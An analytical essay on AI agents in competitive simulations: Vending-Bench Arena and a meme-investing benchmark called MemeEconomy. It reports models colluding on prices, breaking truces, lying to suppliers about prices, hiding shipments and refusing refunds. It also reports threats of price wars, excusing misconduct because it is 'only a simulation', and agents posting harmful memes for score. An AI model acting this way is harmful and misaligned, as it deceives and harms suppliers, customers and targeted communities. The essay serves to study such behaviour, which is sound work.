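Сизов describes how GPT-5.6 Sol broke a pricing agreement with the two other models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

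A one-cent cut could be this effective because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose each of the three machines would sell 20 bottles at $2.15, for a profit of $13 per machine. If Sol takes all 60 sales at $2.14, it earns $38.40 and the others earn nothing. This gain is large enough to explain the betrayal without any wish to hurt its rivals. The agreement made the cut more profitable by keeping the others' prices high.

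Opus 5 broke 11 truces, more than its competitors GPT-5.6 Sol (two) and Kimi K3 (one), according to Andon Labs' count, reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed price floors and ways of dividing up products.

The counts suggest that Opus 5 was an unreliable partner, but they are weak evidence of hostility. A model can only break agreements it has joined, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, so the share of its agreements that it broke would be a fairer measure. It would also help to know who broke each agreement first, since a model that undercuts a partner who has already cheated may only be winning back its customers.

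### The balances, including a common mistake

Some press reports confuse Opus 5's results in the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three-way competition and then gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182. That figure comes from the single-player test, where Andon Labs lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another news report. The mistake suggests that the model that broke the most truces won the competition.

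The table compares the July models with three newer ones that Andon Labs tested in September and reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The July Arena balances are approximate figures from TechFeed.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
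| Kimi K3 (July) | Not compared | about $3,200 | Not compared |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All five models with earnings figures both with and without competitors earned less when they had competitors. This could happen without hostility, since competitors with machines at the same location share customers and have a reason to undercut one another.

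### The models of autumn 2026

None of the three models colluded in the September games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, a sharp change from Opus 5. It faced different competitors than Opus 5 did, but a lack of willing partners can't explain its own refusals.

Misconduct continued in other forms, mostly towards suppliers and customers. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only when the true figure was in the model's working text or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number, so memory lapses should not inflate these findings.

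These acts raise a model's balance at the expense of someone who is not competing with it. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals. A lie takes little effort and can win customers or better terms, so it is weak evidence of spite without knowing more about what the model expected to gain.

### Looking for harm at the model's own expense

None of the acts in these accounts is clearly spiteful. Most either made money at a rival's expense or promised a joint gain, and the few that look more vindictive also have plausible selfish explanations.

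The best candidate for spite is Opus 4.8's frequent threat to start a price war if other agents broke a pricing agreement. It told one group that a competitor called Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", because Opus 4.8 and an ally had deeper reserves. A price war would have cost Opus 4.8 money too. But Opus 4.8 also asked Eastport to restore its old prices and promised not to change its own. The threat was meant to preserve a profitable cartel, and even carrying it out could have been a way to make others comply later. Calling it spite would require evidence that Opus 4.8 continued a price war after it had no prospect of recovering its losses.

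GPT-5.6 Sol's complaint to management also looks vindictive. When Opus 5 matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol demanded that management penalise or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking an agreement that Sol had broken first. Sol was trying to harm a particular competitor, but again it gave up almost nothing by complaining, and removing Opus 5 would have left more customers for Sol.

Opus 5 had earlier passed up the same opportunity. After Sol's betrayal, it sent Sol an angry email but said it would not report what had happened, because Sol had been competitive, not fraudulent. A spiteful model would have welcomed such an easy way to hurt a competitor. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because a report would also have exposed Opus 5's part in the price-fixing.

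Fable 5's cartels and schemes may have contributed to its poor results in the Arena, but its reasoning shows that it expected to profit from them, so any losses they caused don't make them spiteful either.

The end of the year could provide a better test of spite, as the last round does in shorter games. Unsold stock adds nothing to the final balance, so a selfish model should sell its leftovers for whatever it can get, even below cost. These low prices could look like an attack on competitors. Stronger evidence would be a model refusing a competitor's offer to buy surplus stock that the model had no time to sell itself. It would be giving up money to keep the competitor from earning any, which would be hard to explain by self-interest as long as the model understood the offer and its goal was its own balance.

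### Few games and chosen examples

The Arena results come from very few games. GPT-6 Sol won three of four in September, but if three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in average balance and its strong single-player result make luck a less likely explanation. A handful of games can show that a model is capable of rarer conduct, such as planning to control a competitor's supplies, but not how often it happens.

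The competitors also change from round to round. Fable 5 played against one model that accepted cartels and another that never did, whereas Opus 5 played against one that proposed a price floor and then undercut it. Differences in conduct between model versions can therefore come partly from their competitors. Repeating games with the same competitors and replacing only one model would separate the effect of the model from that of its competitors.

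Andon Labs' posts illustrate their findings with short excerpts from emails and private reasoning. These help identify motives, but they are the most striking passages from runs that contain thousands of messages. An excerpt in which a model threatens a competitor doesn't show how often it passed up a chance to do so. To measure hostility, Andon Labs would need to count how often models could have acted against rivals as well as how often they did. It has started to do this by reporting about thirty rejected collusion attempts.

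### Knowing that it is a simulation

Fable 5 also used being in a simulation as an excuse with its customers, considering skipping a payment because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 justified one cartel by reasoning that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that the rules did not clearly prohibit coordinating prices.

The same awareness can make a model more cautious. Opus 4.8 turned down another agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and sometimes considered what penalties the simulation might include. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused collusion on ethical grounds. Both refusals look honest, but Opus 4.8's restraint might disappear if it decided that nobody would punish it. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs similarly speculates that the model's limits depended on how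 easily others could detect the misconduct, not on how much harm it would do.

People also behave ruthlessly in games without meaning harm. According to Retail Systems, Andon Labs' co-founder thinks the comparison with a person playing a video game is imperfect, because it is less clear that models reliably distinguish a simulation from reality. If they don't, models that learn to excuse ruthless conduct in simulations could also excuse it in real business.

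Recognising a test could also change what a model thinks its goal is. As with competitive wording, a model that knows about the Arena's public rankings might infer that it should beat the other models, even if the prompt mentions only the model's own balance.

Suspicion can distort ordinary business decisions as well. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 played the single-player test in November. The model recalled a paper about the benchmark, including the fact that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It took a supplier's closure for a set-up and a customer's complaint for a test question. It also placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and bargained weakly, and finished 12th. The model had no competitors in this test, so the result doesn't show how it treats rivals. But if a model this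 suspicious refused a good offer in the Arena, it might be avoiding a suspected trap rather than trying to hurt the competitor that made it.

### Harmful choices that don't pay

Agents can also do costly harm in a competition without directing it at their competitors. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had language models act as investors in internet memes. In each round, an agent read about a news event, chose a meme and an online community to post it in, and earned "karma", a score based on simulated votes. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they contained slurs, mocked disabled people or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact.

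Harmful memes could earn a lot of karma in a sympathetic community, but moderators removed 30% of them. Harmful memes were on average a worse choice than the alternatives for every event. The agents' prompt included a warning that moderators might remove harmful memes, but not the full scoring system.

Ten models then competed in a tournament in which each could see the others' scores. To estimate how much the harmful choices had lowered scores, Sakib and colleagues replaced the result of each one with the same agent's average result from high-quality humorous memes. By this estimate, nine of the ten agents would have scored higher. Gemma 3 27B, which chose harmful memes 91.7% of the time, finished last with 32,465 karma and would have had 25,048 more with the replacements.

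The agents therefore harmed the people the memes attacked and the communities that received them, not the other agents. They usually lowered their own scores too, as a spiteful player would, but they seem to have expected to benefit from provocative memes and to have accepted the harm to others as a side effect.

Agents above the median score in the tournament chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time, and agents below it 37.8%, which suggests that falling behind did not make them more aggressive. In separate runs with no competitors, all ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach a karma target to survive, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

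After moderators removed an agent's meme, the agent chose another harmful one 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not deter agents. However, the agents that choose harmful memes most often also tend to have more of them removed, so they account for more of the choices made after a removal. This would produce a gap that looks like defiance even if no agent reacted to removals. Comparing each agent's choices after a removal with its own choices at other times would avoid this problem.

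The tournament did give agents a way to hurt a competitor. Agents that posted in the same community in the same round lost karma, so an agent that knew where a competitor was about to post could post there too and lower both scores. If agents did this when a better community was available, despite instructions to maximise only their own karma, it would be much stronger evidence of spite than their choice of memes.
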